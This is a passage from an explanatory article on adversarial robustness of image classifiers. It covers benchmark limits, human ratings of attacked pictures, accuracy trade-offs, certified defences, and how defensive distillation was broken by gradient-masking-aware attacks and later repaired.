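Reaching human performance this way looks hopeless. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that it would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, even with unlimited perfect data. That is roughly a billion times what their record network needed, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best processors of the time. The exact number is uncertain because it comes from extrapolating over nine orders of magnitude, and it applies only to WideResNets with this kind of training. Wu and colleagues' transformer did better with fewer distinct pictures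 of lower quality, so a change of design can still help, but the gain was only about 1.3 points.

### Attacked pictures that people misread

The estimate of human performance comes from a small test. Bartoldson and colleagues' best network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test pictures under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team and the AI model GPT-4 classified the attacked versions of those 2,629 pictures, marking each answer as high or low confidence. The three people later also classified the originals.

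On average, people scored about 25 points lower on the attacked versions. If they had classified all the other 7,371 attacked pictures correctly, their average accuracy on the full set would have been 90.46%, close to the predicted plateau. The researchers took this as a sign that about a tenth of attacked pictures no longer fit their labels.

They also judged each picture individually, counting it as valid if at least two of the four raters labelled it correctly or if one did so with high confidence. By that rule, 727 pictures were invalid, about 7% of the test set. Most of these showed nothing recognisable, but 39% were what the researchers called deceptive, meaning that the network and most of the raters gave the same wrong answer. For instance, one attacked picture of a horse looked to people like a different animal.

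The match between 90.46% and the plateau is suggestive, but the test was small and the raters were not independent of the project. They also mislabelled more than a tenth of the original images, so the attack cannot explain all their errors. Still, it seems clear a budget of 8/255 sometimes lets an attacker change what a 32-by-32-pixel picture shows. In those cases the benchmark counts a network's answer as wrong even though a person would give the same one, so a perfect score would not be a sensible goal.

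Bartoldson and colleagues proposed removing the invalid pictures from the test. Their network's robust accuracy then rises to 79.49%, and the estimate for people rises to 96.46%, so a gap of 17 points remains. One problem is that every removed picture is one their own network got wrong. An attack on a different network would produce different altered pictures, and a different set might be invalid.

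### The cost in clean accuracy

Papers on robust networks usually report clean accuracy but not what an ordinary network would achieve. Bunzel made this comparison for 186 models from RobustBench. Where the accuracy of an ordinary network of exactly the same design was available, the robust models' clean accuracy was lower by an average of 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. The average drop was 4.0 points on CIFAR-10 with an L2 budget of 0.5, which is a weaker threat.

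How much clean accuracy adversarial training loses depends on the comparison. The record CIFAR-10 network, at 93.68%, is about one point behind the ordinary WideResNet that RobustBench includes for reference, but that WideResNet is much smaller and was trained on far less data. The best ordinary classifier in Bunzel's comparison reaches 99.5%, so the robust network makes more than twelve times as many errors on unaltered pictures. For someone who expects few attacks, these extra errors could easily outweigh the benefit.

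### Is the trade-off unavoidable?

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a case in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. Each input has one strong feature, which is +1 or −1 and matches the correct class 95% of the time, and many weak features. Each weak feature is mostly random noise, but its average is shifted towards the correct class by a small amount η.

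Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, with η = 0.03 and noise with a standard deviation of 1. The average of all the weak features then has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its mean is three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, and it gives the correct class 99.9% of the time. A classifier trained for accuracy will rely on this average. But an attacker who can shift every feature by 0.06 moves the average from 0.03 to −0.03, which makes the classifier wrong 99.9% of the time. The attack barely changes the strong feature, so a classifier that uses only that feature is right 95% of the time, with or without the attack.

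A more sophisticated classifier would have the same problem. To be more than 95% accurate, a classifier has to follow the weak features when they disagree with the strong one. The attack creates the same disagreement in inputs where the strong feature was right, which are 19 times as common as inputs where it was wrong. In general, if the strong feature is right with probability p and the classifier's clean error is δ, its robust accuracy is at most δ × p / (1 − p). A classifier with 99% clean accuracy therefore has a robust accuracy of at most 19%.

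The proof is sound, but real pictures may not fit its assumptions. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy Versus Robustness*, measured distances between pictures in several standard datasets. Pictures from different classes were more than twice the usual perturbation budget apart, so the boxes of allowed perturbations around them do not overlap. A classifier that is both accurate and robust on those datasets must therefore exist, and the difficulty is finding it. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* makes the related point that even when such a classifier exists, training on perturbed examples can raise clean error if there is too little data.

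The deceptive pictures somewhat weaken the argument from distance. That argument depends on the original label staying correct everywhere in the box, but for some CIFAR-10 pictures the label becomes wrong somewhere inside it.

Progress since 2017 suggests that much of the observed loss of clean accuracy comes from limited data and training methods. Clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 both rose substantially between the 2017 and 2024 networks, and rose again with the vision transformer. Wu and colleagues also tried several values of β, the TRADES setting that is supposed to trade clean accuracy for robustness. Raising it from 2 to 6 lowered clean accuracy from 95.21% to 93.07% without improving robust accuracy, which fell slightly from 71.22% to 70.69%.

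### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, found that partway through adversarial training, robust accuracy on test pictures peaks and then declines, while robust accuracy on the training pictures continues to rise. Ordinary networks, by contrast, often keep improving on new pictures long after they have learned their training set almost perfectly. The decline is called robust overfitting. It is gradual, unlike the catastrophic overfitting of one-step methods, and it also affects PGD training.

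The simplest remedy is to stop training early, or to keep the best saved copy of the network, as Pan and Yao did. Rice and colleagues found that early stopping alone let plain PGD training match nearly all the more elaborate later methods. Their network scores 53.42% on RobustBench, compared with 53.08% for the TRADES network, which is smaller. They also tried other standard remedies for overfitting, but none by itself did significantly better than early stopping.

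More data also helps. Wu and colleagues trained the same transformer on different mixtures of real and synthetic images and tested it against 40-step PGD. Trained only on CIFAR-10's own images, it had 56.85% robust accuracy and 77.16% clean accuracy. When nine-tenths of the images were synthetic, robust accuracy rose to 73.77% and clean accuracy to 94.40%. Their final networks did not use early stopping.

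### Upper bounds and certified guarantees

AutoAttack scores are upper bounds on robust accuracy, because another attack may succeed where AutoAttack fails, and each score applies to a single norm and perturbation budget. The bound can be far above the true robust accuracy. One defended CIFAR-10 network had a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%, which AutoAttack reduced to 18.5% and a longer search with two of AutoAttack's component attacks reduced to 7.4%. Scores for standard adversarial training have fallen much less under further attacks, but nobody has proved them.

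Randomised smoothing can prove that no perturbation below a certain size will change a classifier's answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, classified many copies of a picture, each with fresh random noise, and took the most common answer. A small perturbation can change each class's share of the votes by only a limited amount. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning class gets at least a share p of the votes, with p above one half, no perturbation with an L2 norm below σ × Φ⁻¹(p) can change the result. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, the guaranteed radius is 0.32. The guarantee has a small, chosen chance of being wrong because the true share has to be estimated from a finite number of copies.

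These guarantees cover smaller changes than those used for the leaderboard scores. A change of 8/255 to all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture has an L2 norm of 1.74, more than five times the radius in the example. Adding more noise gives a larger radius but makes the pictures harder to classify, and each answer requires running the network many times. Croce and Hein judged in 2020 that provable defences could not yet compete with adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at large budgets.

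Other methods can prove robustness at 8/255 directly, but they greatly reduce clean accuracy. One such network on RobustBench has a clean accuracy of only 44.73%. Its proven robust accuracy is 32.24% and its AutoAttack score is 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy must lie between those two figures.

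## How was defensive distillation meant to work, and what did its first tests show?

Defensive distillation changes a network's training labels but not its training images. The defender trains one network on the ordinary labels, then trains a second network with the same architecture to reproduce the first one's probabilities. In the first tests, this cut the success rate of an attack on a handwritten-digit classifier from 95.89% to 0.45%, with little loss of accuracy.

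### Distillation as compression

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, wanted to transfer a large network's knowledge to one small enough for wide use. They trained the small network on both the large network's output probabilities, now usually called soft labels, and the ordinary class labels, or hard labels.

Soft labels contain more information than hard labels. A hard label for a photograph of a BMW gives only the correct class. The large network's probabilities also show that "garbage truck" is an unlikely mistake but far more likely than "carrot". But on easy tasks, the probabilities of wrong classes are tiny. For one handwritten 2, the network might give "3" a probability of one in a million and "7" one in a billion, and for another 2 the reverse. Numbers that small have almost no effect on the loss, so the small network learns little from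 them.

Hinton and colleagues made them larger by dividing the logits by a number T, the temperature, before the softmax:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

At a temperature of 1, this is the ordinary softmax, and logits of 20, 10 and 0 give the first class a probability of 0.99995. At a temperature of 10, the same logits give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. As the temperature rises, the probabilities approach equal values.

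They raised the trained large network's temperature until its probabilities were soft enough, trained the small network at the same temperature, and then set the small network's temperature back to 1 for use. On 10,000 test digits, the large network made 67 errors and a small network trained in the ordinary way made 146. A small network that also learned to match the large one's soft labels at a temperature of 20 made 74.

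Soft labels can teach a network about a class it has never seen. In one experiment, Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the small network's training data. After they corrected the network's bias against answering 3, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test.

### The defensive version

Papernot and colleagues wanted resistance to attack rather than a smaller network, so they used the same design twice. They also trained the first network at a high temperature from the start. The procedure has four steps:

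1. Train a network on the pictures and their hard labels, with the softmax at a high temperature T.
2. Run every training picture through this network, still at temperature T, and record its probabilities as soft labels.
3. Train a second network of the same shape on the same pictures with the soft labels, again at temperature T.
4. Set the second network's temperature to 1 and use it to classify new inputs.

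Their example is a 7 written so badly that it looks like a 1. The hard label is "7", but the first network might assign a probability of 0.6 to 7 and 0.4 to 1. The second network then learns from these probabilities that the two digits look alike.

### Why soft labels might help

With a hard label, the loss keeps falling as the probability of the correct class approaches 1. Training therefore pushes the network towards certainty even when the picture is ambiguous. Papernot and colleagues argued that this makes networks fit their training examples too tightly. With soft labels, the loss for a picture x is

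−Σ_i F_i(x) log F^d_i(x)

where F_i is the first network's probability for class i and F^d_i is the second network's. Suppose the second network is 99% sure that the bad 7 is a 7 and gives the remaining 1% to "1". The loss with the hard label is only 0.01, but with the soft label it is 1.85. The soft-label loss is lowest, at 0.67, when the second network also answers 0.6 and 0.4.

Papernot and colleagues acknowledged a difficulty with this explanation. If the loss is lowest when the two networks agree, perfect training would just reproduce the first network. They attributed the second network's better resistance to real training being approximate and using a limited number of examples.

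They also appealed to a theorem about generalisation, meaning performance on new data. Under this theorem, a training procedure generalises if it fits its training data well and no single example has much influence on the result. They argued that soft labels at a high temperature barely depend on any one example, but didn't claim to have proved that a distilled network generalises better. Even a proof would have limited value against attacks, because the theorem concerns new inputs from the same source as the training data and, as they point out, adversarial examples need not come from that source.

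### Why a high temperature might help

The more direct argument concerns the Jacobian, a table of the rates at which each class probability changes as each pixel changes. If the rates are low, an attacker should need a larger perturbation to change the answer. For a network at temperature T, the rate for class i and pixel j is

∂F_i/∂x_j = (F_i / T) × Σ_l F_l × (∂z_i/∂x_j − ∂z_l/∂x_j)

Papernot and colleagues concluded that if the logits stay fixed, a higher temperature (T) makes the output probabilities less sensitive to changes in the input, because the formula for that sensitivity divides by T. For example, in a two-class network whose logits differ by 2, a small change in that difference shifts each probability by about 0.105 times the change at a temperature of 1, but only 0.0025 times at 100.

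That conclusion does not hold in general. If the logits differ by 20, the network is almost certain of its answer, and the multiplier is about 0.000000002 at a temperature of 1. Raising the temperature to 100 increases the multiplier to about 0.0025.

The argument has a larger gap at its last step, because the defender uses the network at a temperature of 1, where dividing by T has no effect. Papernot and colleagues had an intuition, but no derivation, that the low sensitivity from training would remain "encoded in the weights", since changing the temperature alters neither the weights nor the ranking of the classes. They said that this needed further formal analysis. Carlini and Wagner later found that the network learns larger logits during training, which offset the division by T.

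### The saliency-map attack

The 2015 experiments used a single attack, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) had introduced in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*. FGSM changes every pixel slightly, but JSMA changes a few pixels as much as possible, so its budget is a number of pixels (the L0 norm). The attacker chooses a target class, such as making a 0 pass for a 7, and then proceeds as follows:

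1. Compute how fast the output for each class changes as each pixel gets brighter.
2. For every pair of pixels, add up the effect on the target class (α) and the effect on all the other classes together (β).
3. Keep the pairs that raise the target class and lower the others. Choose the pair with the largest value of −α × β and set both pixels to full brightness.
4. Repeat until the network gives the target class or the number of changed pixels reaches the limit.

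The attack works with pairs of pixels because few single pixels meet both conditions. Suppose one pixel has an effect of 5 on the target class and 0.1 on the others, while a second has effects of −0.5 and −6. Neither qualifies alone, but their combined effects are 4.5 and −5.9, which gives a high score of 26.55.

JSMA made an undefended digit network output the attacker's chosen class in 97.10% of 270,000 attempts. The successful attempts changed an average of 32 of the 784 pixels. The researchers showed altered digits to people recruited online to find out how many pixels could change before people began to misread them. People named the original digit correctly about 90% of the time when up to about 112 pixels had changed, compared with 95.3% for unaltered digits. Their accuracy dropped to 71% beyond that, so the researchers limited the attack to 112 changed pixels.

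In the first of the two papers, JSMA measured changes in the logits, because the softmax made the rates of change extreme and less accurate. In the second, the researchers measured changes in the softmax probabilities when they attacked distilled networks, as Carlini and Wagner learned from them.

### The results

Papernot and colleagues tested two nine-layer networks, one trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and the other on CIFAR-10. For each network, they took 100 test pictures and tried to get every picture classified as each of the nine wrong classes, which gave 900 attempts. JSMA could change at most 112 values per picture, which is 14% of an MNIST picture but under 4% of a CIFAR-10 picture.

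| Training temperature | Attack success, MNIST | Attack success, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| 10 | 6.78% | 47.56% |
| 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| 50 | 1.45% | 6.23% |
| 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

At a temperature of 100, only 4 of the 900 attempts succeeded on MNIST and 46 on CIFAR-10. The overall trend is clear, although with so few successes, small differences between neighbouring rows mean little.

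Distillation at a temperature of 1 barely helped on MNIST, and on CIFAR-10 the attack succeeded slightly more often than without distillation. Papernot and colleagues also trained a digit network on labels softened by a fixed rule, with 0.9 for the correct class and the same small value for every other class. JSMA still succeeded 86% of the time. Nearly all the effect therefore seems to come from the high temperature.

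A higher temperature may also make a model somewhat more robust without distillation. *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax* (Xuan, Yang and Li, 2025) reports that raising the temperature made image classifiers more robust to common image corruptions and to untargeted PGD attacks. However, PGD relies on gradients, so gradient masking could account for part of the improvement against those attacks.

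Distillation had little effect on accuracy, changing it by less than 1.4 percentage points at every temperature that Papernot and colleagues tried. At a temperature of 20, accuracy rose from 80.95% to 81.39% on CIFAR-10 and fell from 99.51% to 99.05% on MNIST. The MNIST drop was only 0.46 percentage points, but it nearly doubled the number of errors, from 49 to 95 in 10,000.

### Smaller gradients and more confident answers

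Papernot and colleagues then measured the gradients available to an attacker on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures. The average size of the gradient was above 0.001 for 4,763 pictures without distillation, but for only 172 after distillation at a temperature of 100. The number with an average below 10^-40 rose from 8 to 7,908.

They summarised this as a reduction by factors of up to 10^30 and took it as evidence of a smoother classifier, but gradient masking would produce the same measurements. Such an extreme reduction doesn't follow from their argument, since a temperature of 100 enters the formula as a division by 100. Gradients this small are also close to the limit of what the 32-bit arithmetic in their experiments could represent.

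The distilled network was also oddly confident, given that the method's soft labels were supposed to discourage overconfidence. Papernot and colleagues averaged the network's confidence over the CIFAR-10 test pictures, counting a wrong answer as zero. The average rose from 71.85% at a training temperature of 1 to 81.06% at 20. The network trained at 20 was right 81.39% of the time, so its average confidence when it was right must have been about 99.6%.

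They also estimated the smallest change that would fool each network. On MNIST, the average rose from 1.55% of pixels to 13.79% at a temperature of 20, close to the attack's limit of 14.29%. On CIFAR-10, it rose from 0.39% of values to 2.56% at a temperature of 50. These estimates are based on JSMA, and a better attack might need fewer changes.

### Tests with other attacks and data

Papernot and colleagues presented the method at a leading security conference in May 2016. Their paper did not test it against FGSM, but two months later Papernot and McDaniel (2016) did so on MNIST in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*. When FGSM could change each pixel by up to 0.3, it fooled an undefended network 88.03% of the time. After distillation at a temperature of 100, its success rate was below 1.5%.

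Results on malware were weaker. In *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification*, Grosse, Papernot and colleagues (2016) trained networks to recognise malicious Android apps from lists of features, such as which hardware an app uses. Their attack could add up to 20 entries to the file in which an app declares such features, but it could not remove any, so the malware still worked. The attack got about 64% of previously detected malware past the undefended network they used as a baseline for testing defences. Distillation lowered this to around 40%, but the distilled networks also missed more unaltered malware. They suggested that the method might need adapting to this kind of data, where each feature is either present or absent and most are absent.

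### The appeal beside adversarial training

Defensive distillation requires less computation than ten-step adversarial training, which adds ten forward and backward passes through the network to every weight update. Distillation needs a second training run, which roughly doubles the computation for training, but it adds none to classifying an input. It also leaves the network's design unchanged, although it does require a softmax or similar output layer with a temperature.

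Defensive distillation also doesn't require the defender to choose an attack, a norm or a perturbation budget for training. In *Extending Defensive Distillation*, Papernot and McDaniel (2017) still called this the method's most appealing aspect, even after other researchers had bypassed the original version. A network trained on FGSM examples may resist only FGSM, whereas distillation seemed less likely to depend on the details of any one attack.

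Papernot and colleagues argued that distillation would not start an arms race, because it was unclear how an attacker who knew about the defence could exploit that knowledge. The 2015 evidence could not establish this, because they did not test an attack designed for distilled networks. They also accepted that other existing attacks might still work.

They left attacks during training to future work, and in all their experiments the training data was clean.

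## Why did defensive distillation fail, and can it be repaired?

Defensive distillation failed because it hid the gradient without removing the adversarial examples. Less than a year after the method was first published, attackers who accounted for the hidden gradient could fool a distilled network on every picture they tried. To repair it, the method's inventors proposed an extended version in 2017, which has had little testing. Others combined distillation with adversarial training, but the combination's robustness comes from the adversarial training.

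### How a high temperature hides the gradient

A network that trains at a temperature of 100 learns logits roughly 100 times larger than usual. Suppose an ordinary network gives a picture logits of 10, 5 and 0, with the 10 for the correct class. At a temperature of 1, the correct class gets a probability of 0.993 and the loss is 0.007. At a temperature of 100, the softmax receives 0.1, 0.05 and 0, so the probabilities are 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32, and the loss is 1.05. Training can lower this loss by scaling the logits up to something like 1000, 500 and 0. The second network learns to match the first at the same temperature, so its logits become large too.

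In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) added up the absolute values of the ten logits for each MNIST image. The average total was 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for one distilled at a temperature of 100.

After training, the defender sets the temperature back to 1, so the softmax receives the full 1000, 500 and 0. The probability of the second class is then about 10^-217. The smallest positive number that ordinary 32-bit arithmetic can represent is about 10^-45, so the computer rounds this probability to 0 and gives the first class a probability of exactly 1.

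The loss changes with logit i at a rate of p_i − y_i, where p_i is the probability of class i and y_i is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. For the ordinary network, the three rates are −0.0067, 0.0067 and 0.00005. For the distilled network, all three are exactly 0. The gradient with respect to the pixels is a weighted sum of these rates, so it is also 0 and gives an attack that follows it no direction in which to change the pixels.

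But multiplying every logit by 100 doesn't change which one is largest, so the network gives the same answer to every picture as before, including the adversarial examples. An attacker who has the weights can divide the logits by 100 before the softmax, which restores the probabilities and the gradient. Any picture that fools this rescaled network also fools the deployed network.

The same effect undermines the case for soft labels. In the example, the first network's soft label at a temperature of 100 gives the correct class a probability of 0.993, just as an ordinary network would at a temperature of 1. Hinton and colleagues avoided this problem by raising the temperature only after training the large network. Katzir and Elovici (2019), in *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn*, left out the second network, training a single network at a high temperature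 and using it at a temperature of 1. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, it was about as accurate and as resistant to attack as a fully distilled network, so the distillation itself seems to have contributed very little.

### Correcting the saliency-map attack

Papernot and colleagues tested their defence with JSMA, an attack that changes a few pixels as much as possible. They measured how each pixel affected the softmax probabilities, but on a distilled network most of those effects round to zero.

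The attack still fails when it uses the logits instead, because JSMA gives every change in a logit equal weight. If the lowest logit rises from −100 to −90, the probability of that class is still practically zero, but JSMA counts the rise against changing the pixel. It might reject a pixel that raises the target class's logit by 10 because the same pixel raises the logit of a class with almost no probability by 15. Distillation enlarges all the logits, which makes this flaw much worse.

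Carlini and Wagner made three changes to JSMA. They measured effects on the probabilities after dividing the logits by the training temperature, replaced the product in JSMA's scoring rule with a difference, and searched for one pixel at a time instead of a pair. The modified attack made a network distilled at a temperature of 100 give the attacker's chosen class for 96.4% of MNIST pictures, whereas the original attack had succeeded 0.45% of the time. The modified attack changed 36.4 pixels on average, which they reported as 4.7% of the picture.

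The same modified attack succeeded only 86% of the time on an ordinary network and had to change 45 pixels. This shows that the near-zero success rate in the first tests came from the attack's scaling, not the network's robustness. Carlini and Wagner had adapted the attack to distilled networks, so the comparison doesn't mean that distillation made the network weaker.

### Attacks that use the logits directly

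A month later, Carlini and Wagner published attacks that do not use the softmax at all. For a target class t, the attacker looks for a small perturbation δ that minimises

‖δ‖² + c × f(x + δ)

where f(x') = max( max over i ≠ t of z_i(x') − z_t(x'), −κ )

The inner maximum is the highest logit among the other classes. If κ is 0, f is how far the target's logit is below that maximum, and it reaches 0 when the two are equal. For example, if the logits are 1000, 500 and 0 and the second class is the target, f is 500. Its gradient does not vanish however large the logits are, because f is computed without converting them to probabilities.

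The constant c balances the size of the change against the need to fool the network. If c is too small, the attack barely alters the picture, and if it is too large, the attack changes the picture more than necessary. Carlini and Wagner found a good value by repeatedly halving the range, running up to 10,000 optimisation steps for each value they tried.

This version minimises the L2 distance. For L0, they ran the L2 attack repeatedly, each time restoring the least important pixel and keeping it fixed, until the attack failed. For L-infinity, they penalised only changes above a threshold, then lowered the threshold by a tenth and tried again.

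They rebuilt the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks from the original distillation experiments and attacked the first 1,000 test pictures from each dataset. Every attack succeeded, with or without distillation. The table shows the average change they needed when they picked the target class at random.

| Data and norm | Ordinary network | Distilled at 100 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L0 (pixels) | 16 | 19 | 19% |
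| MNIST, L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 25% |
| MNIST, L-infinity | 0.16 | 0.18 | 13% |
| CIFAR-10, L0 (pixels) | 13 | 15 | 15% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 82% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 0.013 | 0.023 | 77% |

Carlini and Wagner also repeated the experiment with different temperatures on MNIST, using both JSMA and their own L2 attack. JSMA's success rate fell steeply as the temperature rose, as Papernot and colleagues had reported. With the L2 attack, the distance to the nearest adversarial example had almost no correlation with the temperature (−0.05), so a higher temperature did not move the adversarial examples any further away.

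### Is the larger distortion worth anything?

Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation added almost no value. That seems right for MNIST, where attacks needed only slightly larger changes to the input and the increase did not depend on the temperature. It slightly understates the effect on CIFAR-10, where the L2 and L-infinity attacks needed changes nearly twice as large.

The changes are still tiny in absolute terms, though. An L2 distance of 0.60 equals shifting each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture by 2.8 brightness levels out of 255, compared with 1.5 for the ordinary network. The L-infinity distance of 0.023, measured for attacks aimed at a randomly chosen class, is about 6/255, below the usual limit of 8/255. An attacker who will accept any wrong answer can pick the easiest class, which took an average L2 change of 0.36. That average counts pictures the network already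 got wrong as needing no change. Without them it would be about 0.45, still within the L2 limit of 0.5 that RobustBench uses.

The measured distances are also upper bounds, because a better attack might find closer adversarial examples. Some of the difference on CIFAR-10 could come from the attack working less well on very large logits. Distillation may have made that network somewhat harder to fool, but it gave far less protection than the first tests had suggested. On MNIST, those tests had indicated that an attacker must change around 110 pixels, but 19 were enough.

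### Attacks from an undefended network

An attacker can also get around the missing gradient by computing adversarial examples on another network. Papernot and McDaniel, two of the inventors of defensive distillation, showed this with other researchers in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016). They trained distilled MNIST networks at temperatures of 5, 10 and 100. FGSM examples computed directly on a distilled network failed, but those computed on an ordinary substitute trained to imitate it fooled the distilled network at every temperature.

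Adversarial training did better in the same experiments when the training budget was large enough. A digit network trained on FGSM examples with a budget of 0.3 misclassified 1.31% of transferred examples with changes of that size. A network trained with a budget of 0.15 misclassified 38.54% of those same examples.

Carlini and Wagner fooled the distilled network with adversarial examples made on an ordinary network, so they did not need to imitate the distilled one. Their objective includes a number κ, which sets how far the target class's logit must rise above all the others. A larger κ produces examples that the first network misclassifies more confidently, and such examples transfer better. Between two ordinary MNIST networks, nearly all examples transferred at a κ of about 20. Transfer from an ordinary network to a distilled one required a κ of 40, so distillation made transfer harder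 but did not prevent it.

The transfer results are the clearest evidence that defensive distillation did not remove the adversarial examples, because these results do not depend on rounding or on the distilled network's gradients. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) extends this conclusion to any defence that masks gradients without correcting the model's errors.

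Liu, Zhang and colleagues later reported a faster attack in *Enhanced Attacks on Defensively Distilled Deep Neural Networks* (2017). It also fooled distilled networks every time if the attacker had the weights. They reported two other attacks that did not need the weights.

### Why did FGSM keep failing?

In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel showed that distillation at a temperature of 100 almost completely stopped FGSM on MNIST. A zero gradient does not seem to fully explain this result, because Carlini and Wagner reported that FGSM still failed after they divided the logits by the temperature. They said they did not know why.

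Katzir and Elovici explained part of the failure by distinguishing between targeted and untargeted attacks. Standard FGSM is untargeted and is designed to raise the loss for the correct class. A targeted version is designed to lower the loss for a class the attacker has chosen. In the example with logits of 1000, 500 and 0, the network's probabilities are 1, 0 and 0. The untargeted attack compares these with the correct label, which is also 1, 0 and 0, so every rate of change is zero. A targeted attack aiming for the second class compares them with 0, 1 and 0, so the rates are 1, −1 and 0, which give the attacker a usable gradient.

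They tested this on a network that told two handwritten digits apart, distilled at a temperature of 30. Untargeted FGSM failed, but targeted FGSM and its many-step version succeeded, so attackers did not need a method as elaborate as Carlini and Wagner's.

This explains why untargeted FGSM fails on the unscaled network, but not why it would still fail after rescaling. It is also hard to reconcile with Carlini and Wagner's finding that an older targeted attack stopped working on distilled networks because its gradient was zero. The conflict may come from how a program computes the loss. The gradient survives if the program computes the loss directly from the logits, but the useful gradient may be lost if it rounds the target's probability to zero before taking the logarithm.

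Katzir and Elovici also argued, more broadly, that blocking targeted attacks would make a network unable to learn, because training relies on a strong gradient whenever the network gives a wrong answer, and a targeted attack uses the same gradient. This conclusion goes too far, because an adversarially trained network has usable gradients yet resists many targeted attacks. Changes within the budget do not move its logits far enough to alter the answer.

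### The extended version

In 2017, Papernot and McDaniel accepted that attackers could evade defensive distillation, both through transfer and through optimisation attacks such as Carlini and Wagner's. Their extended version still trains two networks in succession, but it replaces the high temperature with a measure of the first network's uncertainty:

1. Train the first network on the ordinary labels at a temperature of 1.
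2. Run each training picture through it 20 times with dropout, which switches off a random selection of the network's internal units each time. The more the logits vary between runs, the more uncertain the network is about the picture.
3. Give each picture a new label that divides the probability between its correct class and an extra "outlier" class. The most uncertain picture gives 0.9 to the outlier class, and the others give proportionally less.
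4. Train the second network on these labels, also at a temperature of 1, with an additional penalty meant to protect against very small perturbations.

A picture with half the maximum uncertainty, for example, gets a label of 0.55 for its correct class and 0.45 for "outlier". The second network is meant to learn to put unfamiliar inputs, including adversarial examples, into the outlier class. The new labels no longer contain information about which classes resemble each other, so most of the original argument for distillation no longer applies.

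Papernot and McDaniel tested this only on MNIST. The defended network was 97.28% accurate, compared with 98.41% for an undefended one, so it made about 70% more errors. It misclassified fewer than 1% of normal digits as outliers. It gave the right digit or the outlier class for a large share of FGSM-style and JSMA examples with an L2 distance below 4. An optimisation attack based on Carlini and Wagner's still succeeded within a range of its settings.

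The transfer tests were more encouraging than those for the original method. Adversarial examples computed on an undefended network fooled the defended network about as often as examples computed on the defended network, so there was no clear sign of gradient masking. Papernot and McDaniel called their evaluation preliminary.

There seems to be no published attack on this exact method. But in the same month that the method appeared, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) broke ten ways of detecting adversarial examples, including both ideas the method combines.

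One of the ten defences added an outlier class and trained the network to put adversarial examples there. It caught 98.5% of examples from an attacker who did not know about the defence. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the defended network directly, they succeeded every time, and the average L2 change rose only from 2.05 to 2.26. An attacker without the defended network's weights succeeded 98% of the time by transfer.

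Another defence used dropout to measure uncertainty. It held up better than the rest, forcing the attacker to make changes 85% larger on MNIST and 95% larger on CIFAR-10, but it still failed. Extended distillation uses these ideas differently, by building the uncertainty into the training labels, so these results don't prove that it fails too. But it has been tested on only one easy dataset, and both of its components have been broken elsewhere, so there is little reason to rely on it.

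### Distilling from a robust teacher

A more successful repair starts with a first network that is already robust. Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, wanted small networks, suitable for phones, that could withstand attack. They called the first network the teacher and the second the student. Their method (ARD) works as follows:

1. Train a teacher with adversarial training.
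2. Record the teacher's probabilities for each clean training picture.
3. Use PGD to perturb the picture so that the student's loss is high.
4. Train the student to give the perturbed picture the same probabilities that the teacher gave the clean one.

In symbols, the student minimises the average of

α × T² × KL(student(x + δ), teacher(x)) + (1 − α) × L(x, y)

Here KL is the divergence between the two sets of probabilities at temperature T, δ is the PGD perturbation, and L is the student's ordinary loss on the clean picture. The factor T² makes up for the smaller gradients at high temperature. Goldblum and colleagues usually set α to 1, which removes the second term and leaves adversarial training with the teacher's probabilities in place of the hard label.

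### Where the robustness comes from

Goldblum and colleagues' experiments let us separate the effect of distillation from that of adversarial training. The students in the table are all small MobileNetV2 networks with about 2.3 million weights, and the teachers are larger ResNet-18 networks. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD at 8/255.

| Teacher | Student's training pictures | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
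|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Clean | 93.53% | 0.0% |
| Adversarially trained | Clean | 76.86% | 38.21% |
| Ordinary | Perturbed | 84.18% | 44.61% |
| Adversarially trained | Perturbed | 79.47% | 50.22% |
| None (hard labels) | Perturbed | 80.50% | 46.90% |

Distillation gives no robustness without adversarial training of either the teacher or the student. This is true even of the student in the first row, which was trained at a temperature of 30. Its teacher was trained in the ordinary way, so training did not push the student towards inflated logits, and there was probably no masking to make it look robust.

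A student trained on perturbed images with an ordinary teacher does slightly worse than a model adversarially trained without a teacher. Distillation helps only when the teacher is also robust, adding about three points. The student is then more robust than its teacher, which scored 44.46%.

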